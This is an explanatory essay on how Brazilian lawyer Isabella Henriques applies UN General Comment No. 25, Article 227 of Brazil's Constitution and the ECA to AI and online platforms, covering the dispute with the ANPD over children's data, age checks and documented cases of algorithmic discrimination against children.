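# Isabella Henriques on applying UN General Comment No. 25 to AI and platforms in Brazil

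## Isabella Henriques and the legal texts she works from

Isabella Henriques is a Brazilian lawyer and the chief executive of Alana, a children's rights organisation. She argues that the law already obliges the Brazilian state and private companies to put children first when they design, offer or regulate online platforms and artificial intelligence. She derives this obligation from four texts taken together: the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, Article 227 of Brazil's Constitution, the country's Statute of the Child and Adolescent (ECA, its Portuguese initials) and General Comment No. 25, in which a UN committee set out in 2021 how the Convention applies to the digital environment.

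Henriques put the claim most briefly in *Children's Rights by Design in AI Development for Education* (2021), an English article she wrote with Pedro Hartung, a colleague at Alana. They write that all AI that affects children, directly or indirectly, must put their rights and interests first. They treat this duty as existing law, binding on both states and technology companies. To meet it, they propose a standard called "children's rights by design", which means building those rights into a product from the start. A child, here and in most of her work, is anyone under 18.

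### Career and writings

Henriques came to AI through her work on advertising to children. She earned her law degree at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo in 1997 and spent the next decade in commercial and consumer litigation. In 2005 she defended a master's dissertation at the same university on advertising that exploits children's lack of judgement and experience. A year later she joined Alana to run Criança e Consumo ("Child and Consumption"), its programme against marketing aimed at children, and by 2021 she was running the whole organisation.

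Her 2022 doctoral thesis was on children's fundamental rights in the digital environment and was subtitled "the duty to guarantee absolute priority". A book with the same main title followed in 2023. The phrase "absolute priority" comes from Article 227. Hartung (2019) had already paired it with the best interests of the child as the focus of his own thesis, *Levando os direitos das crianças a sério* ("Taking children's rights seriously").

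CPDP's *Isabella Henriques*, her speaker profile for an international data protection conference, lists two further roles: postdoctoral researcher at the University of Cologne, working on children's rights and AI governance, and member of the National Council for Data Protection and Privacy, which advises the ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency. The council seat matters because the ANPD now also enforces the ECA Digital, the 2025 law on digital products and services that children use. AI policy researchers Campagnucci, Tavares and colleagues also interviewed her for *Impactos setoriais da inteligência artificial* (2025), a study covering culture, education and children's rights.

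Alana was founded in 1994. Its first formal case about the internet came in February 2007, when São Paulo's public prosecutors asked for its help with an inquiry into Habbo Hotel, a Finnish site where users bought coins with real money to furnish virtual rooms. The site was meant for teenagers over 13 but had become very popular with much younger children. Instituto Alana's *Crianças e adolescentes primeiro*, a 2026 book on the making of the ECA Digital, records that the organisation objected to the risk of compulsive use, the lack of age checks, insecure personal data and unsuitable content. Most of these objections could also be made to a social network today. In the book's foreword, Henriques and two colleagues, Ana Lucia Villela and Maria Mello, write that the greatest threat is now in the digital sphere, after years in which Alana had worked on television, packaging and shops.

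Most of her published work on AI dates from 2021. She continues her work on advertising in *Inteligência artificial e publicidade dirigida a crianças e adolescentes* (Henriques, 2021). She argues that AI has made advertising as ubiquitous as the internet, reaching everyone at once, all the time, through every connected device. She notes that it also reaches children, even though Brazil already prohibits advertising aimed at those under 12.

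In a second article from that year, *Discriminação Algorítmica e Inclusão em Sistemas de Inteligência Artificial*, Henriques and Sampaio (2021) turn from persuasion to unfair treatment. AI systems extract patterns from data and use them to predict or decide. If the data carry a society's prejudices or leave some people out, the output will repeat the fault without anyone intending it, and the opacity of some machine-learning techniques makes the fault hard to see. Henriques and Sampaio adopt a typology from the Brazilian legal scholars Laura Mendes and Marcela Mattiuzzo, who divide algorithmic discrimination into statistical error, wrong generalisation, the use of sensitive information and the restriction of someone's rights. On this account, a statistically sound generalisation can still wrong a person who doesn't fit it, because people deserve to be treated as individuals.

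Henriques and Sampaio argue that discrimination is worse for children because they meet it while still learning to understand the world and will live with its effects for longest. They add that some children are excluded before any algorithm is involved, because they lack internet access. In the 2019 figures they cite, 89 per cent of Brazilians aged 9 to 17 used the internet, but 3 million did not, and 1.4 million of those had never been online. The article reviews other people's research and some notorious cases. Its claim that children suffer more is a reasonable inference from their age and stage of development, not something the article set out to measure.

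Henriques co-wrote both of the articles that deal most directly with children's rights in AI, and the commentary on General Comment No. 25 described below has many authors besides her. Positions that Alana takes as an organisation are even further from her own words.

### The Convention, Article 227 and the ECA

The UN adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989. It has 196 parties, more than any other human rights treaty, and Brazil brought it into domestic law through Decree 99.710 of 1990. The Convention makes children holders of rights, whereas the law in many countries had treated them mainly as objects of adult care. Article 3 requires that a child's best interests be a primary consideration in all actions concerning the child.

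Henriques's argument draws much of its strength from the Convention's rank in Brazilian law. Congress can give a human rights treaty the rank of a constitutional amendment by approving it with a special majority, but the Convention never went through that procedure. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has held that human rights treaties that have not gone through it rank below the Constitution but above ordinary statutes. Instituto Alana's *Comentário Geral N° 25 Versão Comentada* (2022), the annotated edition of the General Comment, concludes that nobody may treat the Convention as mere guidance. Because of this rank, an ordinary law on AI or advertising also has to be compatible with the Convention.

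Article 227 is a year older than the Convention. It requires the family, society and the State to secure the rights of children, adolescents and young people "with absolute priority". These rights include life, health, food, education, leisure, culture, dignity, freedom and family life. All three must also protect children from neglect, discrimination, exploitation, violence, cruelty and oppression.

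"Absolute priority" is stronger language than the Convention's "a primary consideration", and much of the argument depends on the difference. The article is less explicit about who owes what, and it does not mention companies. In the annotated edition, Alana and the prosecutors interpret "society" as including them, which is a natural interpretation because the word is broad.

The ECA, Law 8.069 of 1990, turns the constitutional rule into a statute. Article 4 repeats the duty and spells out what priority means:

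- children come first in receiving protection and help, whatever the circumstances;
- they have precedence in public services;
- they have preference in the making and carrying out of social policy;
- areas that protect them get a privileged share of public money.

Services, policy and budgets are government responsibilities, so a technology company can learn little about its own duties from this definition. The annotated edition relies on two other articles for those duties. Article 5 forbids subjecting any child to neglect, discrimination or exploitation. Article 71, the closest the ECA of 1990 comes to a rule about product design, gives children a right to information, culture and leisure, and to products and services that respect their condition as people still developing.

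The ECA also distinguishes children, who are under 12, from adolescents, who are 12 to 17, while the Convention counts everyone under 18 as a child. Henriques and Sampaio follow the Convention and say so in a footnote. In the advertising article, Henriques keeps the Brazilian distinction because the ban she mentions depends on it. A reader who misses the switch could easily mistake a rule for under-12s for one that covers everyone under 18.

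### General Comment No. 25

None of these three texts was written to address AI. The Committee on the Rights of the Child, the body of independent experts that monitors the Convention, addresses such gaps by publishing general comments, which explain how the treaty applies to a given subject. General Comment No. 25 covers the digital environment. The Convention itself binds the states that ratified it, but the legal force of general comments is a separate question.

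Work on the text began in 2014, and in March 2019 the Committee invited comments on a concept note. Alana and the prosecutors count 136 submissions, while *Children rights*, an overview by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, counts 135. In the count of 136, about two thirds (90) came from civil society organisations, 29 from states, 7 from national human rights institutions and commissioners, 5 from regional organisations and UN agencies, and 5 from groups of children. This tally doesn't list companies separately, although the annotated edition mentions private institutions among the participants.

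The Committee on the Rights of the Child also consulted 709 children in 28 countries, including Brazil, and its *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* (2021) includes several of their remarks. Some praise technology as a way to get information from all over the world. Others are uneasy, and one child wanted to know what really happens with their data and why anyone collects it. A consultation like this can show what children care about, but not how common each worry is.

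The Committee's definition of the digital environment covers networks, apps, content, connected devices, virtual reality, robotics, biometrics and implants. It also explicitly includes artificial intelligence, automated systems and algorithms, so Henriques can apply the comment to AI without going beyond its text. The Committee adds that digital innovation affects children's rights even when they don't go online themselves, so the comment also covers an offline child whose family is assessed by software.

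Four general principles then serve as a lens for every other right in the Convention.

Under the principle of **non-discrimination**, states should make sure that all children can use digital technology meaningfully, including through free and safe access in public places. The Committee also describes discrimination against children who are already connected, which occurs when automated filtering, profiling or decision-making relies on biased, partial or unfairly obtained data about a child. Henriques and Sampaio quote this passage, which is the strongest link between the UN text and their work on algorithms.

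**The best interests of the child** must be a primary consideration in every action on the provision, regulation, design, management and use of the digital environment. The Committee observes that this environment was not originally designed for children. It describes best interests as a dynamic concept that must be assessed in context, and wants states to be open about the criteria they apply. Assessors must consider all of a child's rights, including the rights to seek information and to be heard. Excluding children from a service may therefore be as contrary to their best interests as exposing them to it.

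**Life, survival and development** is the principle most concerned with danger. The Committee sorts the risks into content, contact, conduct and contract, which roughly mean what children see, who reaches them, how they and others behave, and what commercial terms bind them. Its examples include gambling, sexual exploitation and the promotion of suicide. It asks for particular care in the earliest years, when the brain is most plastic and relationships with caregivers matter most. It writes that digital devices should not be harmful or replace in-person contact. The summary that precedes the annotated edition instead states that using devices can harm a child's development. That may well be true, but this part of the UN text sets a norm rather than reporting a finding.

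**Respect for the views of the child** means that states should involve children when they write laws and policies, and should ensure that digital service providers consult children when developing products. The Committee adds that consultation must not turn into monitoring or needless data collection.

A related idea, evolving capacities, follows under its own heading. Children gain understanding and independence gradually and unevenly, so protection that suits a child of six may be intrusive at sixteen. The annotated edition lists evolving capacities as a fifth item under the general principles, though it still gives their number as four.

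### How Alana brought the Comment to Brazil

The UN issued the Comment in March 2021. By April, Alana had produced an unofficial Portuguese translation, *Comentário geral n° 25 (2021) sobre os Direitos das Crianças* (2021), and Henriques spoke at the Latin American launch.

The larger effort was the annotated edition of 2022, which Alana produced with the public prosecutors of São Paulo state. Henriques and Hartung are among its ten authors from Alana, who wrote it with three prosecutors. The partnership was practical because Brazilian prosecutors can sue companies and public bodies over children's rights. The edition's stated aim is to make the Comment easier for authorities to apply, including the prosecutors' office.

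The edition prints the full UN text on grey pages and explanations on white ones, usually with the relevant Brazilian statutes. Where the Committee warns against using facial recognition and risk profiles unfairly against children suspected of offences, the note refers to Brazilian research on algorithmic racism. The authors apply the passage on children in armed conflict to police operations and organised crime, and mention an app that warns residents of Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo about shootings. They also point out where the UN text differs from Brazilian law, which, for example, does not speak of "rehabilitation" for adolescents who break the law.

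This makes the edition useful to a prosecutor, but it also takes the commentary further than the Comment, most clearly on advertising. The authors read Brazilian law as already forbidding all advertising aimed at children, citing the Consumer Defence Code and a resolution of Conanda, the national council for children's rights. The Committee's own prohibition, as they summarise it, is narrower. It covers targeting based on a child's real or inferred characteristics, along with techniques such as neuromarketing and immersive advertising.

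In June 2022 Moara Oliveira, a member of Alana's staff, emailed the commission of jurists drafting an AI law for the Senate and attached Alana's submission, three UNICEF documents on AI and children's data, the General Comment, and the article by Henriques and Sampaio.

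## Absolute priority for children over commercial interests

Henriques holds that a company may not put its commercial interests ahead of a child's. Her argument for this has four premises, which she spreads over several writings:

1. Children hold rights of their own and are at a distinct stage of development, so the law cannot treat them as small adults.
2. Article 227 places duties on society as well as on the family and the state, and companies are part of society.
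3. General Comment No. 25 extends the Convention's rights to AI and online platforms.
4. When a child's interests conflict with a company's, the child's interests prevail.

Hardly anyone in Brazil disputes the claim that children are not small adults. Henriques and Sampaio reject what they call the "miniadulto" view, which the law abandoned decades ago. Costa and Damasceno (2026) recount in *As plataformas digitais e o princípio do melhor interesse da criança* that the Minors' Codes of 1927 and 1979 dealt only with abandoned or delinquent children and treated them as objects of state intervention. The 1988 Constitution replaced this approach with rights for every child. The other three premises are more open to challenge.

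### Absolute priority and best interests

Brazilian lawyers often use "best interests" and "absolute priority" together, but the terms mean different things. "Best interests" is a standard for working out what is good for a child, which depends on the child and the situation. Costa and Damasceno define it as a requirement that judicial, administrative and political decisions affecting children aim at whatever best serves their dignity, protection and full development. "Absolute priority" is a rule that puts children's rights ahead of competing claims.

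Suppose a school uses an AI tutor that records pupils' voices. The best-interests question is whether the tutor, including its recording, is good for those pupils. If it is not, absolute priority means the company cannot justify continuing to record by pointing to the money it would lose by stopping.

The Convention makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration", which leaves room for other considerations to outweigh them. Absolute priority comes from Article 227 of the Brazilian Constitution, so the strongest part of Henriques's claim depends on Brazilian law. Her argument would be weaker in a country that had ratified the Convention but had no equivalent of Article 227.

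"Absolute" has more than one possible meaning, even within Brazilian law. Hartung analyses absolute priority using the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy's distinction between rules, which either apply or don't, and principles, which judges weigh against each other. Hartung argues that absolute priority is both a rule and a principle with a high weight. In a hard case, a strong enough competing right can outweigh even a heavy principle, but not a rule that applies. Henriques's wording, that children's rights "always" prevail over the interests of those who process their data, is closer to a rule.

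### Whether Article 227 binds companies

Instituto Alana has twice told the ANPD that the duty on society extends to private companies, in *O melhor interesse de crianças e adolescentes e as bases legais aplicáveis* (2023) and *O melhor interesse de crianças e adolescentes e a base legal* (2023). Even if it does, it remains open whether anyone could enforce the duty against a company without a statute that says what the company must do.

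There is a good case that Article 227 of the Constitution can be enforced against companies. The Constitution gives fundamental rights immediate application, and Brazilian courts have enforced them between private parties. In 2005 the Supreme Federal Court held that a private association of composers could not expel a member without giving him a fair chance to defend himself. Hartung likewise argues that absolute priority has both direct and indirect effects between private parties. A direct effect would let a child, or a prosecutor acting for children, rely on Article 227 against a company. With an indirect effect, a judge would apply an ordinary law, such as the consumer code, but interpret it in light of Article 227.

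But under the Constitution, only a law can oblige anyone to do something or refrain from it. Article 227 sets no penalty or procedure. Its ban on exploiting children is clear enough for a judge to apply to a company, but nobody could derive from it a duty to check users' ages by a particular method or publish a risk assessment twice a year. Costa and Damasceno, who want strong protection for children, conclude that gaps in the legislation make it hard to hold platforms to a duty of care.

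The indirect route has already produced results. CNPD's *Relatório Consolidado*, a 2026 report by a working group of the ANPD's advisory council, describes the agency's investigation of TikTok. The agency concluded that asking users to state their age was not enough. It relied on the general duties of prevention and security in the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, and interpreted them strictly because the users were children. Henriques coordinated the working group, but the report is a joint text and other members led the writing of that chapter.

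Companies therefore have duties under Article 227, but these are fairly general. They must not exploit or discriminate against children, and they must expect courts and regulators to interpret other laws in children's favour. Detailed duties about product design require legislation, which is one reason Alana worked to get the ECA Digital passed.

### The legal force of General Comment No. 25

Unlike the Convention, the General Comment does not rank above ordinary Brazilian statutes, because it is an interpretation of the treaty and was never signed by any state or approved by the Brazilian Congress. The Committee on the Rights of the Child itself describes the text as explanation and guidance for states.

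There is still a substantial case for deferring to the Committee. The states that wrote the Convention created it to monitor compliance, and it draws on years of reviewing their reports. It also consulted states and experts in two rounds before adopting General Comment No. 25. If its interpretations carried no weight, each government would judge its own compliance. In the Diallo case of 2010, the International Court of Justice said that it should give great weight to the interpretations of a comparable body, the UN Human Rights Committee, though it was not obliged to follow them. In 2021 the Court departed from the view of the UN committee on racial discrimination. A Brazilian judge could reasonably treat the General Comment in the same way and follow it unless there is a good reason not to.

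The Convention's rights to privacy and information aren't tied to any technology, so they would apply to AI even if the Committee had never written about it. The Committee's authority matters more for specific rules that aren't in the Convention's text. For example, it wants states to ban by law the profiling of children of any age for commercial purposes, and to make companies publish assessments of their impact on children's rights.

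Both recommendations are addressed to states. The Committee writes that businesses "should respect children's rights" and that states must make sure they do. A platform doesn't break the Convention by ignoring the General Comment, although a state that lets it do so may. To argue that the company itself has a legal duty, Henriques has to rely on Article 227 or a statute.

### The dispute over legitimate interest

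Henriques applies the priority of children most strictly to their personal data. Under the LGPD, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis. For ordinary data, the bases listed in Article 7 include consent, performance of a contract, protection of credit and the "legitimate interest" of a third party or of the controller, the body that decides how the data are used. The stricter list in Article 11, for sensitive data such as health records, omits all of these except consent.

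Article 14 requires that any processing of data about children and adolescents be in their best interest. For children, whom the ECA defines as those under 12, it also requires a parent's specific consent, with narrow exceptions for contacting the parents or protecting the child. The article has no provision on whether the other legal bases remain available.

Legitimate interest is valuable to companies because it lets them process data without asking permission. Henriques and Sampaio argue that it can never justify processing a child's data, because the child's best interest must always prevail. In a passage from her 2023 book that Instituto Alana quotes, Henriques adds that companies could not rely on it even if Article 7 did apply to children. The article excludes legitimate interest wherever the person's fundamental rights and freedoms prevail, and in her view a child's always do.

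Henriques's conclusion goes further than her premise supports. Even if children's interests override a company's whenever the two conflict, they don't always conflict. For example, the maker of a mathematics app might study pupils' wrong answers to find and rewrite a confusing exercise, which would improve the product and give pupils a clearer lesson. Her conclusion would rule out legitimate interest as the legal basis for this, though her premise gives no reason to forbid it.

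Alana has a better argument for a complete ban. Legitimate interest is a flexible basis, and the company itself judges whether it applies, so outsiders may learn of a misuse only after the harm. Alana argues that excluding the basis in advance makes the law more predictable. It cites a public note in which the São Paulo bar association doubted that the ANPD had put enough resources into children's data to examine cases one by one. It also cites Italy, where the authorities stopped TikTok from moving its personalised advertising onto this basis. A ban that catches some harmless uses may be worth having if regulators can't reliably detect the harmful ones. This is a practical judgement about enforcement, and it could change if the regulator became stronger.

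Henriques also made the case with four co-authors in a submission by Data Privacy Brasil (2022), a research organisation, and the São Paulo bar's commission on children's rights. They argued that only the Article 11 bases were compatible with the Constitution, the ECA and Article 14.

The ANPD decided otherwise, after a public consultation in September and October 2022 that received 78 contributions. Its advisory council, on which Henriques now sits, voted on the question in November. According to CNPD's *Ata da 4ª Reunião Extraordinária do Conselho Consultivo* (2022), all 13 valid votes were for allowing the bases in both Article 7 and Article 11, although the acting chair had said before the vote that the council had reached no consensus.

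Sabbat (2023), in *Voto nº 12/2023/DIR/AS/ANPD*, gave the reasons for the agency's decision. Arthur Sabbat, the director responsible for the case, compared three readings of Article 14:

| Reading | Sabbat's assessment |
|---|---|
| Parental consent is the only basis for children's data | Parents could keep a child out of school by refusing to let the school process the child's data |
| Only the Article 11 bases apply | The law defines sensitive data by the kind of data, not the kind of person, and a ban in advance could block uses that benefit the child |
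| The bases in both articles apply if the child's best interest prevails | The best reading, though not a "blank cheque" for companies |

The school example is a good objection to relying on consent alone, but Henriques and Alana don't do that. They accept the Article 11 bases, several of which need no consent. They disagree with Sabbat about contract, credit protection and legitimate interest, the three bases that Article 11 omits.

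The ANPD's board adopted the third reading by four votes to none, as its *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo do Conselho Diretor nº 11/2023* (2023) records. The official wording of 22 May 2023, which the ANPD later reproduced in a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, allows children's and adolescents' data to be processed under the legal bases in Article 7 or Article 11, provided that the young person's best interest is "observed and prevailing". This must be assessed in each case. The agency thus agrees with Henriques that the child's interest comes first, but disagrees that this excludes any legal basis in advance. Sabbat also noted that the statement binds only the ANPD, so a court remains free to adopt Henriques's reading.

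The General Comment gives Henriques less support here than one might expect. The Committee wants children to be able to object to the processing of their data unless the controller demonstrates "legitimate, overriding grounds", which implies that a controller will sometimes have such grounds. The Committee's proposed ban on commercial profiling suggests that profit would not be one of them. The Convention also allows national law to protect children more strongly than the treaty does, but the word "never" in Henriques's claim has to come from Brazilian law.

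Later guidance has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. In September 2023 Alana commented on the ANPD's preliminary study of legitimate interest. It noted that the study treated this basis as a residual option for children's data. If the agency kept the option at all, Alana wanted it to make companies publish the test by which they weighed their interest against the child's, and prepare a data protection impact report every time. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *Tomada de Subsidios em Direitos de Criancas* (2024), the agency then published a guide to legitimate interest that clarified some points about children, and in June 2024 it opened a consultation on rules for children's data. After the ECA Digital widened its responsibilities, the agency took the subject off its regulatory agenda, intending to address it in all of its work.

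The CNPD working group found the same disagreement when it gathered views between December 2025 and January 2026. The consumer institute IDEC and the São Paulo bar wanted an express ban on relying on legitimate interest to process children's data for commercial purposes. The Marist child-defence centre CMDI and the group Family Talks replied that the real problem was a lack of clear criteria, and that broad bans would create legal uncertainty. The working group did not choose between them and asked the ANPD to consider all 99 recommendations it had collected, including one from the bar to restrict the three disputed bases. The dispute now matters less for advertising, because the ECA Digital forbids profiling children to target them with advertisements, whatever legal basis a company invokes.

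### When children's own rights conflict

Absolute priority can justify ranking a child's privacy above a company's revenue, but not above the same child's safety, because privacy and safety both have priority.

Hartung proposes a method for such cases. A judge first applies any rule that already settles the matter. If there is none, the judge weighs the child's conflicting rights and interests against each other and disregards everyone else's. He wants a wide range of people to help decide how much weight each right gets. This gives "absolute" a workable meaning, because it excludes competing adult interests but still allows the child's own to be balanced. However, his leading examples are court cases about removing a child from its parents, where the judge can study one child. A platform's designers make one choice for millions of children whose interests differ. The Conselho Digital, an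 industry body, told the working group that a block suitable for a child of 8 doesn't suit an adolescent of 16. Its members have a commercial interest in looser rules, but the point is sound, and the Committee makes a similar one about children's evolving capacities.

Age checks are the clearest case of privacy against safety. A platform can't protect children if it doesn't know which users are children, and finding out requires data about them. The working group calls this a real regulatory paradox. Contributors from civil society, industry and universities agreed that self-declared age is not enough, and that age checks must not become a pretext for mass surveillance. They disagreed about the method:

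- Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a digital rights coalition, favoured cryptographic proofs that confirm an age band without revealing who the user is.
- Geledés, a Black women's organisation, preferred the national taxpayer number to facial recognition, because a leaked face scan can cause harm for life.
- Meta wanted app stores or operating systems to send every app a signal of the user's age, which would also move much of the work away from Meta.

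Another contributor, Plataforma 12, reported that one football club had registered the biometric data of about 30,000 children aged 2 to 14 for entry to its stadium, with no legal basis or impact assessment. A security measure can itself violate children's rights on a large scale. The Committee requires any interference with a child's privacy to have a basis in law and a legitimate purpose, collect as little data as possible, be proportionate and respect the child's best interests. It applies similar limits to tools that detect sexual abuse material in encrypted services. These requirements rule out careless measures, but two people applying them in good faith could still disagree about the same age check.

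Protection can also conflict with access to information and free expression. The Committee accepts filters and other safety measures only if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate, and it says the reasons for them should be explained to children in language they understand. Content controls should block harmful material without otherwise limiting children's access to information. Filters that are too strict could also cut off online contact with others who share their experiences, which the Committee says can help children in disadvantaged or vulnerable situations express themselves.

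Henriques and Sampaio write that children should be protected in the digital environment, not from it. They take this principle from Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, who wrote in 2019 about a code to protect children online. Their examples of the benefits to children include a UNICEF chatbot against discrimination towards Venezuelan children in Brazil, and an autistic child who developed language skills by talking to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The principle makes companies responsible for making their services fit for children, and it weighs against simply shutting children out.

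Denham's phrase is less helpful when a company can't or won't make a service safe. Yoti, an age-check company that contributed to the working group, recommended age checks for social media inspired by Australia's minimum-age law. Supporters of such a law could say it protects children within the digital environment by closing one dangerous part of it, while opponents could say it protects them from that environment by excluding them. The phrase doesn't settle who is right, which depends on how much harm the service does, what children would lose without it, and whether a safer version is possible.

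## Child rights by design and impact assessments for AI systems

In their 2021 article on algorithmic discrimination, Henriques and Sampaio describe what happens when developers forget children while designing AI systems. For example, developers train and test most facial recognition systems on adults, so the systems make more mistakes with children. Henriques and Sampaio warn that such a mistake can affect a child's education, behaviour and later job prospects, perhaps for life.

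### The cases in the 2021 article

Many of the article's examples concern adults. They include Compas, software that US courts used in sentencing, an Amazon recruitment tool that discriminated against women, and the Apple Card, whose credit algorithm New York regulators investigated. Henriques and Sampaio acknowledge this but argue that such systems also affect children through decisions about the adults in their families and communities. That is plausible, since a child loses out when an employer or a bank wrongly turns a parent away, but the article has no data on it.

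The cases about children vary in strength. One is only an accusation that Instagram promoted body ideals harmful to teenage girls, and another is only a suspicion that facial recognition in US schools targeted Black pupils. Two others, from Buenos Aires and the UK, deserve a closer look.

In April 2019 Buenos Aires began comparing live video from its subway stations with CONARC, a national list of people with outstanding arrest warrants. Henriques and Sampaio write that the youngest alleged offender the system identified was under four years old. Their source, MIT Technology Review's *Live facial recognition is tracking kids suspected of being criminals* (2020), reports that the child was listed in CONARC, with a birth date in October 2016 and an accusation of causing serious injury, but doesn't report that any camera matched him. Human Rights Watch's *Argentina* (2020), the investigation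 behind the story, gives a similar entry, a three-year-old wanted for aggravated robbery, as an example of the list's errors.

The investigation found at least 166 children in versions of the list from May 2017 to May 2020, most of them aged 16 or 17. The list had no photographs, so the system took them from the population registry. Argentine children have to renew their identity cards only between the ages of 5 and 8 and again at 14, so the system could be looking for a 13-year-old with a picture of a small child.

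The best-known figure in Henriques and Sampaio's article is that, according to US government tests, the Buenos Aires facial recognition algorithm did six times worse on children aged 10 to 16 than on adults aged 24 to 40. The figure comes from Human Rights Watch's *Facial recognition system and children’s rights* (2020), a letter to the city's mayor. Human Rights Watch calculated it from laboratory tests of three algorithms from NtechLab, the Russian company that reportedly developed the system's facial recognition. It compares only false matches, and the tests used posed photographs in ideal light. Nobody measured the difference in the Buenos Aires subway, where blurred images would probably have made the errors worse.

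Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran the laboratory tests for the US standards institute NIST and reported them in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. Their summary, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduces, also reports more false positives among children and the elderly. In the same tests, false positives were generally high for East Asian faces, but low with a number of algorithms developed in China. This suggests that such errors depend on how developers build a system, and that developers could reduce them for children too.

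Official documents also confirm the article's claim that the city tested the system only on adult employees before launch. The known victims, however, were adults, including a man whom the police held for six days. The city replied, in a statement quoted in the Daily Times' *Rights group criticizes Buenos Aires for using face recognition tech on kids*, that it had registered no malfunction since September 2019. The Rio Times noted in October 2020 that no minors were known to have been arrested. The lifelong harm that Henriques and Sampaio fear was therefore a well-founded risk in Buenos Aires, but not yet documented. A better example of actual harm to a child appears in *Coded Bias*, a documentary they cite for another purpose, in which London police wrongly detain a boy after a false match by such a system.

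In April 2023 an appeals court upheld a ruling that the use of the Buenos Aires system was unconstitutional and barred the city from restarting it until it met a series of requirements, according to CELS (2023), an Argentine human rights organisation. The system was still suspended when Brodersen's *Reconocimiento facial* (2025) described similar systems spreading through Argentina's provinces. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) found that the city was still adding surveillance cameras.

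The UK case dates from 2020, when the pandemic had stopped school exams, including the A-levels that decide university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, instead calculated A-level grades from teachers' rankings of pupils and each school's earlier results. An outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record could therefore get a lower grade than her work deserved. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which were usually more generous, and this favoured private schools. After protests, the authorities abandoned the calculated grades within days.

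Henriques and Sampaio rely on a Brazilian news report and describe the main fault correctly. They add that poorer and Black students were disadvantaged, but give no figures. The failure came from judging individuals by their school, not from testing on adults. Most A-level candidates had also turned 18 by results day, so they were no longer children under the Convention's definition.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

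Since 2021 children have begun to use generative AI themselves, often for schoolwork. Alana's *O algoritmo que discrimina* cites a 2024 national survey in which 37 per cent of Brazilian students, and 70 per cent of those in upper secondary school, used generative AI for school research. It also summarises a study that the researcher Tarcízio Silva carried out for Alana in September 2025. Because Brazilian law requires schools to teach Afro-Brazilian and Indigenous history and culture, Silva tested whether the free versions of seven AI services could help with simple tasks related to that requirement.

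In one test he asked each service for a musician from every Brazilian state, then for a Black musician from each, then for an Indigenous one. He counted how many answers contained at least one error:

| Request | Answers with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Musicians in general | 77% |
| Black musicians | 87.5% |
| Indigenous musicians | 100% |

In another test, he asked for five objects, instruments or buildings suitable for a mathematics lesson. None of the 35 answers included anything African or Indigenous unless he asked for it. When he did, some answers included made-up objects. In a third test, about careers, two services named only long-dead historical figures as Black professionals, which did not happen when the request didn't mention race.

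The percentages make the tools look less accurate than they are, because a single mistake in a list of more than two dozen musicians counts as an error. The requests also differ in difficulty, since less has been written about Indigenous musicians and a service may have had less to draw on. The result is the same for a pupil who needs the information, but the cause affects what a developer should fix. The study was a small exploratory experiment on services that have since changed, and it did not measure what pupils learned or how they felt. It still provides good evidence that these tools were less reliable on material that Brazilian schools are required to teach.

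The study also found such a failure in a Brazilian service, although these failures are often attributed to tools being developed abroad. Maritaca's answer, quoted by Alana, was that no list of Indigenous artists was possible because no information was available. Henriques and Sampaio point out that companies in the global North develop most of the tools used in the South, with data centred on the United States and western Europe. A developer in the same country may understand local needs better, but still has to test for them.

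Campagnucci and colleagues describe another kind of discrimination in a 2025 report for the research centre InternetLab, based on 17 expert interviews and more than 100 documents. Criminals, and sometimes classmates, use image generators to turn ordinary photographs, mostly of girls, into sexual ones. The harm comes from what the tool allows people to do and can occur even when the tool makes no errors, so testing its accuracy would not reveal it.

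### The remedies that Henriques and Sampaio propose

Henriques and Sampaio write that law alone will not solve the problem and that there are no ready-made formulas. They mostly propose principles for the people who build and oversee AI.

**Auditability** means someone can examine how a system works and check its results. An independent auditor in Buenos Aires could have asked for test results by age and found none for children. **Explainability** means people can get an understandable reason for a decision. This would help a teenager police stop after a false match, but only once the harm has begun. Henriques and Sampaio want developers to balance the two with transparency.

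They also call for teams that are diverse in ethnicity, gender, religion and professional background, and for more women and Black people among developers, investors and policymakers. A diverse team is more likely to notice who is missing from the data. The article doesn't test how much difference this makes, and these teams would still include only adults.

Henriques and Sampaio's last remedy is **participation**. People affected by a technology should help design, test and audit it, and children should take part from the first design through evaluation. Henriques and Sampaio insist that the other measures won't be enough unless developers listen to children in language, formats and time suited to them. They propose publicly available protocols for doing so.

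These principles don't require a developer to do anything by a particular date, or to stop if the results are bad. Child rights by design and impact assessments are attempts to make the principles more concrete.

### Child rights by design

Child rights by design means building children's rights into a product from the start. To do this, designers need to know which rights are at risk. They can find out through a child rights impact assessment, a study of how a law, product or system may affect children's rights. Assessors carry it out before and during use, so it also shows whether the designers' changes have worked.

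The phrase "child rights by design" adapts "privacy by design", an approach that Ann Cavoukian developed in the 1990s at the privacy regulator of Ontario, Canada. Hartung set out a "children's rights-by-design" standard in a 2020 brief for UNICEF, and he and Henriques applied it to AI in education the following year. Henriques is an early advocate of the standard, but Hartung deserves more credit for it. It is not clear who first used the phrase.

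Campagnucci and colleagues argue that popular generative AI tools were not built with children's rights by design, and so do not account for differences in children's development, literacy and ability to judge the tools' answers. They credit this argument to Cavoukian and Rodrigo Nejm, who co-leads Alana's digital work. They credit Henriques with the separate point that prioritizing online activity over in-person contact and time in nature can harm children's development.

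General Comment No. 25 never uses the phrase "child rights by design". The Committee on the Rights of the Child asks for "privacy-by-design" in paragraph 70, and for both privacy and safety by design in paragraphs 77, 88, 110 and 116. Paragraph 95 is closest to the broader idea. There the Committee wants providers of health technology to "embed children's rights within the functionality, content and distribution" of their services.

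A homework assistant that keeps its data secure and blocks dangerous content could pass a narrow test of privacy and safety but still discriminate by giving Indigenous pupils worse answers. Hartung, Henriques and others extend "by design" to all of a child's rights. The extension is theirs, but it is reasonable because the Committee wants every right in the Convention respected online.

Impact assessments have firmer support in the text. The Committee addresses each of these requests to states:

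- **Paragraph 17:** make sure that digital service providers "actively engage with children" when developing products.
- **Paragraph 23:** make assessments compulsory for laws, budgets and other administrative decisions, and promote their use by public bodies and businesses.
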